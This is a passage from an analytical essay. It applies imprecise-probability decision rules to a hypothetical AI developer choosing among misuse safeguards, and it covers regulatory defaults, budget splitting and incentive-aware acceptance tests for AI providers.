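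The example only partly supports this reply. Moving p from 0.49 to 0.54 reverses the order of two of the fifteen pairs. Moving each end of the range inwards by 0.05 makes four of the thirteen incomparable pairs comparable, so by a simple count the range is more sensitive. But the errors differ in kind. Two analysts who choose p = 0.49 and p = 0.51 will give a board opposite rankings of the filter and protection of weights. Analysts who use ranges cannot contradict each other in this way if their ranges share even one value of p, because one safeguard cannot be both ahead of and behind another at that value. At worst, one analyst will rank a pair that the other calls incomparable.

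An analyst might accept the range and then average over it to get a single p. DiGiovanni objects that equal weights have the same flaw as the principle of indifference, because the answer depends on how one describes the problem. Giving equal weight to every p between 0.28 and 0.70 produces an average of 0.49, which puts protection of weights ahead of the filter. Giving equal weight to every value of the odds, p/(1 − p), produces an average p of about 0.55, which puts the filter ahead. Account monitoring ranks first either way, but the order of the other two depends on whether the equal weights apply to p or to the odds.

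### Ignorance and even odds

A single probability can also hide how little someone knows. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, illustrates this with two coins. A person knows that one is fair, but knows only that the other's chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. The philosopher James Joyce, who defended sets of probabilities in papers from 2005 and 2010, thinks it is a mistake to give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins. Schoenfield quotes his 2005 argument that someone who does this for the second coin is "acting as if he has some reason to rule out those possibilities" in which its chance is not 0.5.

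Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much there is). A developer with 2,000 fully classified attack records, 980 of them mostly untrained, would put p at 0.49. A developer who took the midpoint of the range from 48 partly classified records would get the same p and the same ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a measure of how much the evidence leaves open about a statement, which is 1 minus the statement's lower probability, minus the lower probability of its negation. This is 1 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.42 for the 48 records, but it is always 0 for anyone with a single p, however little evidence they have.

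Defenders of single probabilities reply that ignorance is reflected in how easily a probability changes with new evidence. Someone who treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely raises their probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.67 after seeing one head. If they had already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, another head would raise it only to about 0.505. A developer could therefore report p = 0.49 and add that a few more records might change it substantially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this cannot justify preferring to bet on a coin known to be fair, but a developer writing a report doesn't need to justify a bet. It only needs to tell readers how firm the ranking is, and an estimate with a note on its stability does that fairly well, unlike a bare ranking.

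The width of a probability range is an imperfect guide to how much evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other, the range may be wide despite plenty of evidence.

Slight new evidence works like the slight improvement in the small-improvement test. If investigators established that one of the 19 unclear cases involved mostly untrained attackers, the range for p would become 0.30 to 0.70, and the filter and protection of weights would still be incomparable. But a developer who had thought that p was exactly 0.50 would have to put the filter ahead. A defender of single rankings can say that this does no harm if the report includes the margins, since readers will see that the two are nearly level. But the near-tie is also misleading, because readers who see only the small margin might conclude that the choice hardly matters. At p = 0.49 the filter trails by only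 0.08, while across the range it could be anywhere from 1.76 behind to 1.60 ahead.

### Suspending judgement and choosing anyway

DiGiovanni argues against always acting on a best guess, using the example of whether a pause in AI development would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. A pause could give safety researchers and governments time to prepare. It could also come while AI models are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to help, or bind only the cautious developers while others catch up. In the example, a person thinks hard about the question and finds that the evidence favours neither side, but the two sides don't seem equally plausible. If forced to answer, they would say that a pause lowers the risk.

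DiGiovanni claims that this forced answer need not be what the person believes. Nearly 34,000 people have signed an open letter in favour of a pause. If the number rose to 40,000, someone who had suspended judgement could reasonably continue to do so. DiGiovanni offers this only as an illustration and is not confident that people should suspend judgement in this case.

DiGiovanni separates beliefs about an option's consequences from beliefs about what to do, in response to the objection that whatever people choose reveals their best guess. People can use expected consequences to narrow their options as far as the evidence allows, then choose among the rest for other reasons, such as moral duties that do not depend on consequences. A developer might fund account monitoring because it has promised its customers better protection against stolen accounts, without believing that monitoring has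 the highest expected net benefit.

This seems right about belief, but it does not justify withholding a forced guess. DiGiovanni is willing to grant that such a guess may be better than any other exact answer. If so, it is informative, and the developer can report it, clearly labelled as a forced guess, without using it to rank the safeguards.

Critics also complain that using sets of probabilities permits almost any choice. In a 2020 paper that DiGiovanni discusses, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen compares a charity that distributes antimalarial bednets with one that grants wishes to sick children. Bednets may increase population growth, which could affect resources, wild animals and technology for centuries. Some plausible ways of weighing these effects make the bednets worse than the wishes, so maximality permits either donation.

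DiGiovanni replies that the problem comes from the aim, which counts every effect on everyone, however distant. With an ordinary aim, such as avoiding injury, no plausible distribution makes it better to walk blindly into a road. DiGiovanni adds that changing one's beliefs to get more agreeable advice would be motivated reasoning. The six-safeguard example has a fairly narrow aim, the net benefit over one year, yet maximality still keeps four of the six. A board that finds this unhelpful has good reason to ask for better evidence about attackers, but not for a narrower range on the same evidence.

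### Accuracy and rewards for honest forecasts

Some philosophers hold that all rules about what to believe must rest on accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth. A probability of 0.9 for a true statement is more accurate than one of 0.6. Schoenfield argues that on this view, evidence like that about the second coin can never require a person to hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

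The first of two proofs assumes that accuracy is a number from 0 to 1, and that small changes in a single probability make only small changes in its accuracy. It also assumes that no probabilistic belief is *dominated*, meaning that another belief is more accurate in one case and at least as accurate in the other. For example, the range from 0.28 to 0.70 for the statement "the attackers are mostly untrained" might score 0.7 if the statement is true. As a single probability rises from 0 to 1, its score when the statement is true covers everything from 0 to 1, so some single probability also scores 0.7. This probability and the range must also score equally if the statement is false, since otherwise one would dominate the other. Some single probability is therefore exactly as accurate as the range, whether the statement is true or false.

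The second proof allows scores that are not numbers, but covers only ranges centred on 0.5, such as the one for Joyce's coin. By symmetry, such a range is equally accurate whether the coin lands heads or tails, and so is a single probability of 0.5. If the range were more accurate in one case, it would be more accurate in both, and the single probability would be dominated. The same reasoning works in reverse, so neither is ever more accurate than the other. Schoenfield concludes that if a range is never less accurate than 0.5, accuracy cannot explain why everyone who knows that a coin is fair should give heads a probability of 0.5. Anyone who wants accuracy to explain this should therefore deny that ranges are even permissible.

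For a developer, the more important point is that the theorem guarantees only that some single probability matches the range in accuracy. Which one does so depends on the measure of accuracy, and nothing in the proof suggests that it would be the analyst's best guess. Someone who reports a range should not claim that it is more accurate than any single probability would be. They can still claim that it reflects the evidence better, unless they think that accuracy is all that matters. Carr's *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that sets of probabilities come out ahead only under some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule. Schoenfield does not think that people must have an exact probability for everything, since it may sometimes be indeterminate what a person's attitude is.

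A related argument concerns *scoring rules*, which grade forecasts against what happens. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes that an event has a probability of 0.60 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.60 and 0.25 for reporting 0.70, so the rule rewards honesty. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule that gives numerical scores can reward honesty in this way when forecasters report sets of probabilities.

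Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) derive a version of this result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. If an honest report must score at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's set, the scoring rule has to give all forecasts the same score, so the forecaster gains nothing by being honest.

Singh and colleagues get around this by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose the developer asks an expert for a range, acts on it, and pays the expert a share of the resulting benefit. If the developer announces that it will average the two ends, an expert who believes 0.28 to 0.70 can report just 0.49 and earn the same. So the developer instead announces only the probability of using each possible weighting of the ends, and draws one after the expert has reported. If it draws 30% for the low end and 70% for the high end, it acts on p = 0.574.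 A false report of either end would lead to worse decisions under some of the draws, so the expert does best to be honest. This works only if the decisions are fine-grained enough that different beliefs lead to different decisions. A choice among six safeguards is too coarse, because every p between 0.40 and two thirds leads to account monitoring.

Given these results, single numbers make it easier to hold developers accountable. An auditor can score a developer's probabilities year after year, but has no equally simple way to score its ranges. That is a good reason to ask for a number, but it does not make the number a more honest report. Singh and colleagues point out that attempts to score ranges can even reward false precision.

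### What forecasters lose by being vague

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) begin *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with this case and then measure how much such vagueness reduces accuracy.

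Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions all had yes-or-no answers, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers calculated Brier scores for the original forecasts, then made the forecasts coarser by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated the scores again.

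Two bins represent phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that something is likely. With two bins, forecasts of 55% and 95% both become 75%. Three bins represent low, moderate and high confidence, and seven represent the verbal scales in US intelligence guidelines, which run from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows the percentage by which rounding increased the Brier score, where higher scores are worse. Each pair gives the mean across questions, followed by the median.

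| Rounding | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean Brier score) | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Seven unequal bins | 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 6.1 / 1.7 |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9 / 1.2 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 3.3 / 2.4 | 40.4 / 10.2 |
| Three bins | 11.8 / 7.3 | 5.9 / 3.6 | 17.8 / 11.0 | 236.1 / 54.7 |
| Two bins | 31.4 / 22.1 | 15.0 / 9.9 | 48.6 / 30.1 | 562.0 / 141.7 |

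Every percentage is a loss, and all but two of the 32 are statistically significant. The superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most. Their percentages are large partly because their errors were small before rounding. A forecast of 3% for something that does not happen has a Brier score of 0.0009, and rounding it to 25% raises the score to 0.0625.

Rounding forecasts to seven bins reduced accuracy only slightly for most people. Friedman and colleagues also found that the smallest number of bins at which rounding did no measurable harm averaged 6.1 across questions, and 11.3 among superforecasters. People could make finer distinctions if they had an hour of training in probability, worked in a team or answered more questions, while education and numeracy made little difference. Everyone in the study gave numbers, so it does not directly compare people who forecast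 in numbers with people who forecast in words.

### From elections to epidemics

This is strong evidence against hiding a number you already have. It is much weaker evidence against holding a set of probabilities, because Friedman and colleagues never scored a set. They replaced each forecast with another single number, for example changing an analyst's 62% to 64%. Someone whose evidence supports only a range from 0.28 to 0.70 has not discarded a more exact belief, and does not claim that p is the midpoint, 0.49.

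The study still poses a challenge to anyone who reports a range. Many foreign policy analysts thought world politics was too complex for exact probabilities, but rounding even the untrained forecasters' numbers lost information. People may therefore know more than they can justify, so a team that privately puts p near 0.60 should not assume its hunch is worthless just because it cannot defend it.

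Rare catastrophes are a harder case because forecasters get little feedback. In the tournament, people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. But suppose one expert puts the annual risk of an AI-enabled epidemic at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Twenty years without an epidemic would have a probability of 98% on the first view and 82% on the second, so two such decades would barely help to show who was right. Untested estimates can be far off, as with the forecasters who greatly overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory trial.

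The Brier score also barely penalizes the errors that matter most for rare events. If the true risk is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% raises the expected penalty by only 0.009², or about 0.00008. But an analyst who used that forecast would estimate the harm a safeguard prevents at ten times its true value.

Friedman and colleagues examined very low probabilities only as a group, in the lowest of their seven equal bins, which runs from 0 to 14%. For all forecasters together, rounding the forecasts in this bin increased the Brier score by 3.4% on average but reduced it by 0.5% at the median. On a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, rounding reduced the error by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate on both scores. This suggests that most people's very low forecasts were often too extreme, which is a reason not to put much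 trust in an exact figure such as 0.02% from someone without a track record.

DiGiovanni adds that decisions usually depend on several uncertain quantities at once. If a risk model multiplies four quantities, and the highest plausible value of each is twice the lowest, the highest plausible result is sixteen times the lowest. Even good forecasts of each quantity can therefore fail to determine which of two safeguards ranks higher.

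The tournament results are more relevant to p than to the chance of an epidemic, because p's plausible values lie in the middle of the scale and forecasters would get a new answer each year. That feedback would be patchy, though, since investigators could not classify the attackers in 19 of the 48 past cases. If some people have good records on similar questions, the developer should ask them for a number and report it.

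### Excuses for a favoured safeguard

A regulator might suspect that a developer is using incomparability as an excuse. If no safeguard is better than the others, the developer can pick the cheapest and claim that the choice is consistent with the analysis.

The six safeguards cost the same in the example, but suppose the filter were 0.1 units cheaper. Net benefit already subtracts cost, so this saving is equivalent to the 0.1 improvement in the small-improvement test and does not make the filter better than protection of weights. A developer who says "they were incomparable, so we took the cheapest" is treating incomparability as a tie. At p = 0.28, choosing the filter would give up 1.66 units of net benefit. But maximality and E-admissibility both permit the filter, so the regulator could criticise the developer's reason but could not show that the choice was wrong.

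A developer can also adjust the range to keep a favoured safeguard on the list. If it moved one record from "mostly untrained" to "unclear", the lower bound on p would fall from 14/50 to 13/50, or 0.26. Identity checks would then equal screening at that end of the range, so maximality would no longer rule them out.

Point rankings are just as easy to manipulate. Suppose the developer estimates p by deciding how many of the 19 unclear cases to count as mostly untrained. If it counts five or fewer, p is at most 19/48, or about 0.396, and protection of weights ranks first. If it counts six to 17, account monitoring ranks first. With 18, account monitoring and the filter tie, and with all 19, the filter ranks first. A board that sees only the final ranking can't tell that the developer made this decision.

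A developer can justify some safeguards more easily with a ranking and others by reporting incomparability. If it wants the filter, reporting incomparability is easier, because it can choose the filter without claiming anything about the 19 unclear cases. To rank the filter first, it would have to claim that all 19 involved mostly untrained attackers, which investigators could challenge. A developer that wants to protect weights would do better with a ranking, which needs a less extreme assumption and makes the choice look like a result of the analysis.

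*Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, by Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, argues that without new evidence it can be rational to move from an imprecise belief to a precise one, but never the other way. By that standard, a developer who has been planning on p = 0.60 cannot switch to a wide range because the ranking turns out to be inconvenient. A regulator can guard against both kinds of manipulation by requiring the developer to decide, before calculating anything, how it will treat unclear cases and how it will choose among incomparable safeguards.

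### When each kind of report misleads more

A single ranking misleads most when the order reverses well inside the range and the difference is large on both sides. This is the case for the filter and weight protection, since either could be ahead by at least 1.60. The problem is worse if the team chose a value of p only to fill in a form and none of them believes it, because readers will mistake the number for the team's judgement.

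A report of incomparability misleads more when the developer leaves out an estimate from someone with a good record on similar questions. It also misleads when the reversal is slight. Account monitoring and the filter are incomparable because the filter is ahead when p is above two thirds, but the filter leads by at most 0.10, while account monitoring can lead by up to 1.16. A board told only that the two were incomparable could fund the filter in good faith, risking a loss of up to 1.16 units for a gain of at most 0.10.

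## How to choose among the safeguards that remain

E-admissibility leaves the developer with the content filter, protection of model weights and account monitoring, each of which is best for some p between 0.28 and 0.70. The developer can fund only one of them in full, so unless it first gathers more evidence, it will have to choose by some criterion other than expected net benefit over the whole range.

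### Doing nothing is also an option

If a board cannot agree on which of three incomparable safeguards to buy, it may adjourn and buy nothing that year. The analyst should list buying nothing as an option from the start, with its own payoffs. It prevents no harm and costs nothing, so its net benefit is 0 whoever attacks. Even the filter, which has the lowest lower expectation of the three safeguards, has an expected net benefit of at least 1.12. All three are better than buying nothing at every p, so disagreement about which is best does not justify buying none.

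The figure of 0 assumes that the developer has no other use for the money. If spending the money elsewhere would produce a fixed net benefit, maximality would keep that option if the benefit were at least 2.35 and rule it out otherwise, because screening synthetic DNA orders is better than any lower fixed benefit. Under E-admissibility, the threshold would be 2.40.

Doing nothing can also mean not releasing the model that year. Suppose this would avoid 7 units of harm if attackers are mostly untrained or 8 if they are mostly skilled, while users and the developer would lose 5 units of benefit. The net benefit would be 2 or 3 units, and its expected value would be 3 − p. This is the highest of any option when p is between one third and one half, so holding the model back would join the three remaining safeguards. Its lower expectation, 2.30, would be the highest of the four. These numbers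 are invented, but a real list could easily omit this option because nobody thinks of it as a safeguard. If the developer does release the model, the choice is again among the other three safeguards.

### A second criterion for the remaining safeguards

Levi allows a decision-maker to apply a second criterion, such as security, to the E-admissible options. An option's security can mean its lower expectation or its worst outcome. Account monitoring ranks highest on both measures. Its lower expectation is 2.28, compared with 1.20 for protection of weights and 1.12 for the filter. Its worst outcome is 2, compared with 0 for each of the others.

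Gamma-maximin, applied to all six safeguards from the start, picks screening instead. A security test applied after maximality also picks screening, because the option with the highest lower expectation always survives maximality. Only E-admissibility removes screening before the security test. Levi regards security as something a person may value once their probabilities can't narrow the choice further, rather than as a pessimistic opinion about what will happen. On this view, a developer may prefer a steady safeguard, but only among those that could be best.

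Levi's order of tests is also less sensitive to the bounds of the credal set. With the lower bound at 0.28, it still selects monitoring unless the upper bound falls below 0.43, whereas Gamma-maximin stops selecting screening as soon as the lower bound rises above 0.35. But Levi's procedure is very sensitive to the estimated net benefit of screening. If that estimate were 2.40 instead of 2.35, screening would be E-admissible and the security test would select it, and nobody can measure a safeguard's net benefit to within 0.05 units.

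The procedure can also be hard to explain to a board. Suppose the supplier of weight protection drops out. Screening is then the best available option when p is below 0.35, so it becomes E-admissible, and it is chosen because its lower expectation is higher than monitoring's. The developer would switch from monitoring to screening because it had lost an option it wasn't going to buy. Levi accepts such reversals as a result of probabilities too indeterminate to rank every option. Losing weight protection also changes the choice under minimax regret, but from screening to monitoring.

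### Considerations outside the net benefit

Levi does not require anyone to use security, and says that second criteria express a person's goals and values rather than their probabilities. A developer could therefore consider things that the common unit leaves out, such as reversibility. Engineers can loosen a filter in a day, while rebuilding a data centre to protect weights commits the developer for years. Fairness may also matter, since monitoring intrudes on every customer's privacy and a filter turns away some legitimate users. Who bears the remaining risk may matter too, especially if those people had no say in the release.

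Ease of reversal favours the filter, customers' privacy favours protection of weights, and security favours monitoring, so whoever chooses the criterion after seeing the list in effect chooses the safeguard. The developer should therefore write down its criteria, in order, before anyone calculates the expectations. It could also ask someone who has not seen the results to judge the safeguards on each criterion. It should also check that no criterion repeats something already counted in the net benefit, as would happen if the filter's net benefit already included the harm to users it turns away.

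Another weakness of a strict order of criteria is that a trivial advantage in privacy could decide between safeguards whose expected net benefits differ by more than a unit. It is better to ask how much a consideration such as privacy would have to be worth to decide the choice. The table assumes that the consideration adds the same amount to a safeguard's net benefit in both states, and shows the number this amount must exceed for the safeguard to be better than a rival at every p.

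| Safeguard that gains | To beat the filter | To beat protection of weights | To beat monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | – | 1.76 | 1.16 |
| Protection of weights | 1.60 | – | 1.50 |
| Monitoring | 0.10 | 0.60 | – |

A board can use these numbers without putting an exact value on reversibility or privacy. If it agrees that these considerations favour monitoring by more than 0.60 units, monitoring is better than both alternatives at every p in the range. If privacy counts against monitoring, the board would have to value it at more than 1.50 units for protecting the weights to be better at every p.

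### Splitting the budget

Monitoring is worth least when p is low, and protecting weights is worth least when p is high, so spending on both protects the developer against either mistake. If 20% of the money goes to protecting weights and 80% to monitoring, the net benefit is 2.40 whoever attacks. No other division can guarantee more, because at p = 0.40 no safeguard, and therefore no mixture of them, is worth more than 2.40.

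This split is not better than any of the three remaining safeguards. Compared with monitoring alone, its lower expectation is 0.12 higher, but its expectation at p = 0.70 is 0.30 lower. Minimizing the largest regret gives almost the same split, with about 24% for weights. The largest regret under that split is about 0.46, compared with 0.60 for monitoring alone.

All these figures assume that a fifth of the money buys a fifth of the benefit. Fixed costs can remove the advantage of splitting the budget, as in the earlier example, where setup took a tenth of the full budget for protecting weights and the split's value fell to 2.31 and 1.96. Splitting does even worse when a safeguard works only at full strength. If a fifth of a weight-protection programme stops no thieves, the developer gets four fifths of monitoring's benefit and wastes 0.2 units on weight protection. The split is then worth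 2.2 against untrained users and 1.4 against skilled groups, compared with 3 and 2 for monitoring alone.

The two safeguards may also interact. If they stop some of the same attacks and the overlap is worth more than 0.12 units in both states, the split guarantees less than monitoring alone. An interaction can also help, for instance if monitoring reveals a group preparing to steal the weights. Before splitting the money, the developer should ask its engineers what 20% of it would buy.

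### When simply picking is acceptable

*Picking and Choosing* (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes two ways of selecting something. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when they take something because they prefer it, and pick when they are indifferent and have no reason to take one thing over another. Shoppers often pick among identical goods. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of taking one sweet from a bowl of apparently identical ones.

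The developer has reasons for each of the incomparable safeguards, which makes the decision unlike one between identical sweets. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses such hard cases, where reasons support every option but weighing them does not settle which to choose. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, takes the broader view that picking is appropriate whenever reasons fail to single out an option, and argues that it needs a different kind of justification from choosing. A developer that picks the filter can defend the claim that its reasons did not settle the matter, though it cannot defend the filter as the best safeguard.

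That claim is difficult to defend here. Suppose the developer draws lots, giving each of the three safeguards an equal chance. The draw's expected net benefit is (4 + 0 + 3)/3 = 7/3 against untrained users and (0 + 4 + 2)/3 = 2 against skilled groups, or 2 + p/3 overall. Monitoring is worth 2 + p, so it beats the draw at every p in the range, by between 0.19 and 0.47. If the draw were on the list, maximality would rule it out, even though E-admissibility permits each safeguard the draw could select. This is because the filter and protection of weights are best at opposite ends of the range, and a draw that might select either is not best anywhere.

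Picking is easier to accept when a mistake would lead to little loss at any p, as with two suppliers of nearly identical monitoring software. It also makes sense when further comparison would use more resources than it could save. The filter and monitoring do not meet the first condition. Wrongly choosing the filter can lead to far greater losses than wrongly choosing monitoring, so the developer has a reason to choose monitoring.

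Stone distinguishes picking from holding a formal lottery and from acting on a hunch. For a regulator, a lottery has the advantage that outsiders can witness it, whereas a private pick could conceal a motive, such as wanting a safeguard that inconveniences fewer customers.

### Seeking what is good enough

Another approach is to decide what outcome would be good enough, then look for the safeguard that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this *robust satisficing* in *What Makes A Good Decision?* The idea is popular among analysts who use Robust Decision Making, a method that the RAND Corporation developed around 2000 for long-term policy. They simulate many possible futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. In one early application, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with technology subsidies under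 1,611 combinations of assumptions.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine a version for sets of probabilities. They object that E-admissibility and maximality let a single distribution keep an option on the list, however many others count against it, while Gamma-maximin depends only on the most pessimistic distribution. The filter illustrates the first objection because it stays on the list despite being best in only the top 8% of the range for p.

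The table shows the share of that range in which each safeguard's expected net benefit reaches a given threshold. Screening is included for comparison.

| Threshold | Filter | Protection of weights | Monitoring | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 48% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.30 | 30% | 35% | 95% | 100% |
| 2.50 | 18% | 23% | 48% | 0% |
| 2.75 | 3% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Among the three remaining safeguards, monitoring ranks first for thresholds between 1.20 and 2.64. Above 2.64, protecting the weights ranks first, because a very high threshold favors a safeguard that occasionally does extremely well. A developer that describes its aim as "good enough" can therefore take the largest gamble if it sets its threshold that high.

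Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by analogy with voting. If each distribution votes only for the option it ranks first, monitoring gets 63% of the range, protection of weights 29% and the filter 8%. Now suppose a supplier offers three almost identical versions of monitoring, each best in a third of monitoring's part of the range. Each gets about 21%, so protection of weights wins with 29%. If each distribution instead approves every option that meets a fixed threshold of 2, all three versions still get approval from every distribution. Avoiding this vote-splitting is useful because how finely an analyst divides the options is largely arbitrary.

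Robust Decision Making normally uses a threshold based on regret, but the same argument leads Mogensen and Thorstad to prefer a fixed one. With a regret-based threshold, adding or removing an option can change which of the others count as satisfactory. They also point out that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could now prevent it, so a catastrophe is not just an outcome much worse than the best available one. Nehring disagrees about consistency, arguing in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009) that a robust choice properly depends on which other options are available.

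A more serious objection is that measuring a share of the range seems to bring back the exact probabilities that the developer could not defend. At a threshold of 2, protection of weights beats the filter by 52% to 48% if equal stretches of p count equally, but the filter wins by 69% to 31% if equal stretches of the odds, p/(1 − p), count equally instead. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that if no member of the set is the one correct distribution, a measure of the set's size is not a probability that any member is correct. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and it is weaker where a correct probability exists but is unknown. Much of the developer's range is of this kind, because it comes from 19 cases that had true answers but that investigators could not classify.

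The objection does not apply when a safeguard meets the standard at every p. Monitoring, for example, is worth at least 2 at every p, however one measures the range. The test then requires only that the lower expectation reach the threshold, and several safeguards may pass. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that robust satisficing could be a necessary condition, with the choice among the options that meet it made on other grounds.

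### Matching the set to the stakes

The developer might also ask whether it needs the whole range from 0.28 to 0.70. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) proposes that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a person should have in a probability judgement before relying on it. The formal version replaces the single credal set with several nested ones. A judgement that holds throughout a larger set deserves more confidence, and a further rule assigns larger sets to higher-stakes decisions.

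In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) compares the sets to groups within a scientific community. The smallest contains only the leading members, the next adds all full professors, and the largest includes everyone. Agreement among the leaders may be enough for a minor decision, while a major one calls for agreement throughout the community.

The 48 past cases could provide such a series of ranges: 0.45 to 0.52 if the unclear cases resemble the clear ones, 0.28 to 0.70 without that assumption, and 0 to 1 if the developer doubts that past attacks help predict next year's. Maximality leaves only monitoring under the narrowest range and all six safeguards under the widest.

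Hill's maxim therefore helps least where the stakes are highest. The narrowest range might be enough for deciding which accounts to review first, but a decision that could affect the chance of an epidemic calls for more confidence, and possibly for a wider range than the developer started with. A developer that narrows the range because it wants a single answer applies the maxim backwards. Thinking harder will not justify a narrower range either, because, as Weirich notes in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, even unlimited reflection cannot make up for missing information.

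The method's main advantage is that it makes explicit how much confidence a decision requires. In 2017, the philosopher Richard Bradley (not the Bradley who wrote *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*), Casey Helgeson and Hill applied the idea to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the panel uses five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", alongside a scale of likelihoods. Safety teams could report p in the same way, with one range for each level of confidence, and let someone else decide which level the choice requires.

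### Who should make the choice

Hill considers it desirable in many policy decisions for experts to supply the facts and for policy makers or other representatives of society to supply the values. Once only E-admissible safeguards remain, much of the choice among them depends on values, such as how cautious to be and whose losses count. Knowing more about attackers gives the developer's engineers no special authority on those questions.

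There are still practical reasons to leave part of the choice with the developer. It knows which safeguards its staff can run well, and it will have to maintain whatever it buys. But the developer pays for the safeguard and loses any customers the safeguard annoys, while most of the harm from a failure may fall on people outside the company. If the analysis leaves several safeguards to choose from, the developer will therefore tend to take the one that suits its business.

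A regulator can correct for this and apply the same degree of caution to every company. It may also be able to divide safeguards among developers when a single developer cannot split its own effort between them. If two of ten similar developers protected their weights and eight monitored accounts, the average net benefit per developer would be 2.4 whoever attacked, and no developer would have a half-built programme. This works only if attackers don't switch targets. Skilled groups could look for weights at the eight companies that had not protected them, and untrained users could move to the two without monitoring.

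The affected public has the strongest claim to decide which losses matter most, but it cannot easily judge evidence about attacks, some of which must stay confidential. Independent experts could reasonably set the ranges for p, while the regulator, after consulting the public, set the level of confidence and a minimum standard. The developer would then choose among the safeguards that met the standard. If the standard were an expected net benefit of at least 2 at every p, monitoring would be the only one of the three safeguards to qualify.

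### A default in favour of protection

A regulator could also tell developers to take the more protective safeguard whenever the analysis leaves the choice open. In the main example, the regulator would first have to define "more protective", because no safeguard prevents the most harm in both cases. Each safeguard costs 1 unit, so the filter prevents 5 units of harm from untrained users and 1 from skilled groups, protection of weights prevents 1 and 5, and monitoring prevents 4 and 3. If "more protective" meant preventing the most harm in the worse case, developers would take monitoring, which prevents 3 units in that case.

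The default is more useful when safeguards differ mainly in cost. Suppose a stricter form of monitoring would prevent 1 more unit of harm regardless of who attacked, but would cost between 0.6 and 1.5 units more, because nobody knows how many legitimate customers would leave. The stricter version could be anywhere from 0.4 units better to 0.5 units worse overall. The default selects it, which gives a developer that prefers the cheaper version a reason to find out what the stricter one would cost.

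Such a rule is easiest to justify when the harm is irreversible and falls on people who did not accept the risk, while the developer bears the extra burden. It is harder to justify when users bear that burden. Biology students who lose access to a useful tool are also members of the public, and a regulator that ignored them would underestimate the burden of every safeguard.

### Acceptance tests for self-interested developers

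A regulator that lets developers choose their safeguards must still keep out those whose safeguards do not work, even though developers know more about their own systems than it does. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) asks when a regulator can design a scheme that only compliant providers have a reason to enter. Each provider pays a fee, the regulator tests the outputs of the provider's system, and the results determine how much the provider may earn, up to a cap. The scheme works if every compliant provider can expect to earn more than the fee and no non-compliant provider can.

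If a provider can earn the full cap by passing a single test and earns nothing by failing, a non-compliant provider's chance of passing must be no higher than the fee divided by the cap. That is 6% with a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the values in one of the paper's experiments. The more a licence is worth, the harder the test must be to pass by luck, unless the regulator raises the fee. Providers are presumed non-compliant until the test results show otherwise, so the burden of proof is on them.

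Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists exactly when the distributions of test results that count as non-compliant form a closed, convex set. In a convex set, any mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. This is also a credal set, but its members describe how a system performs on tests rather than who might attack it.

A checklist can fail the condition. Suppose a system is non-compliant if it lets through at least 10% of biological attacks or at least 10% of cyberattacks. System A lets through 4% and 14%, and system B lets through 14% and 4%, so both are non-compliant. A provider that answers each request with A or B with equal probability lets through 9% of each kind of attack and meets both requirements. But its expected earnings from any licence are the average of what it would earn with A alone and with B alone. If it cannot earn back the fee with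 either system, it cannot do so with the mixture, so no scheme can admit the mixture while deterring both A and B.

The paper uses three prohibited distributions over three possible results to demonstrate the problem. A provider that mixed the three distributions equally obtained a licence from a regulator that checked its results against each one separately. The provider had no reason to seek a licence from a regulator that also prohibited every mixture of them.

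Prohibiting all mixtures closes the loophole but excludes some compliant providers. In the checklist example, the two failure rates would have to add up to less than 10%, which would exclude an honest provider with 6% on each. Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use a weighted average instead. Requiring an average failure rate below 8% would admit that provider and exclude A, B and their equal mixture. It would also admit a system that stopped every biological attack but let through 15% of cyberattacks, so the regulator has to decide which of these errors is worse.

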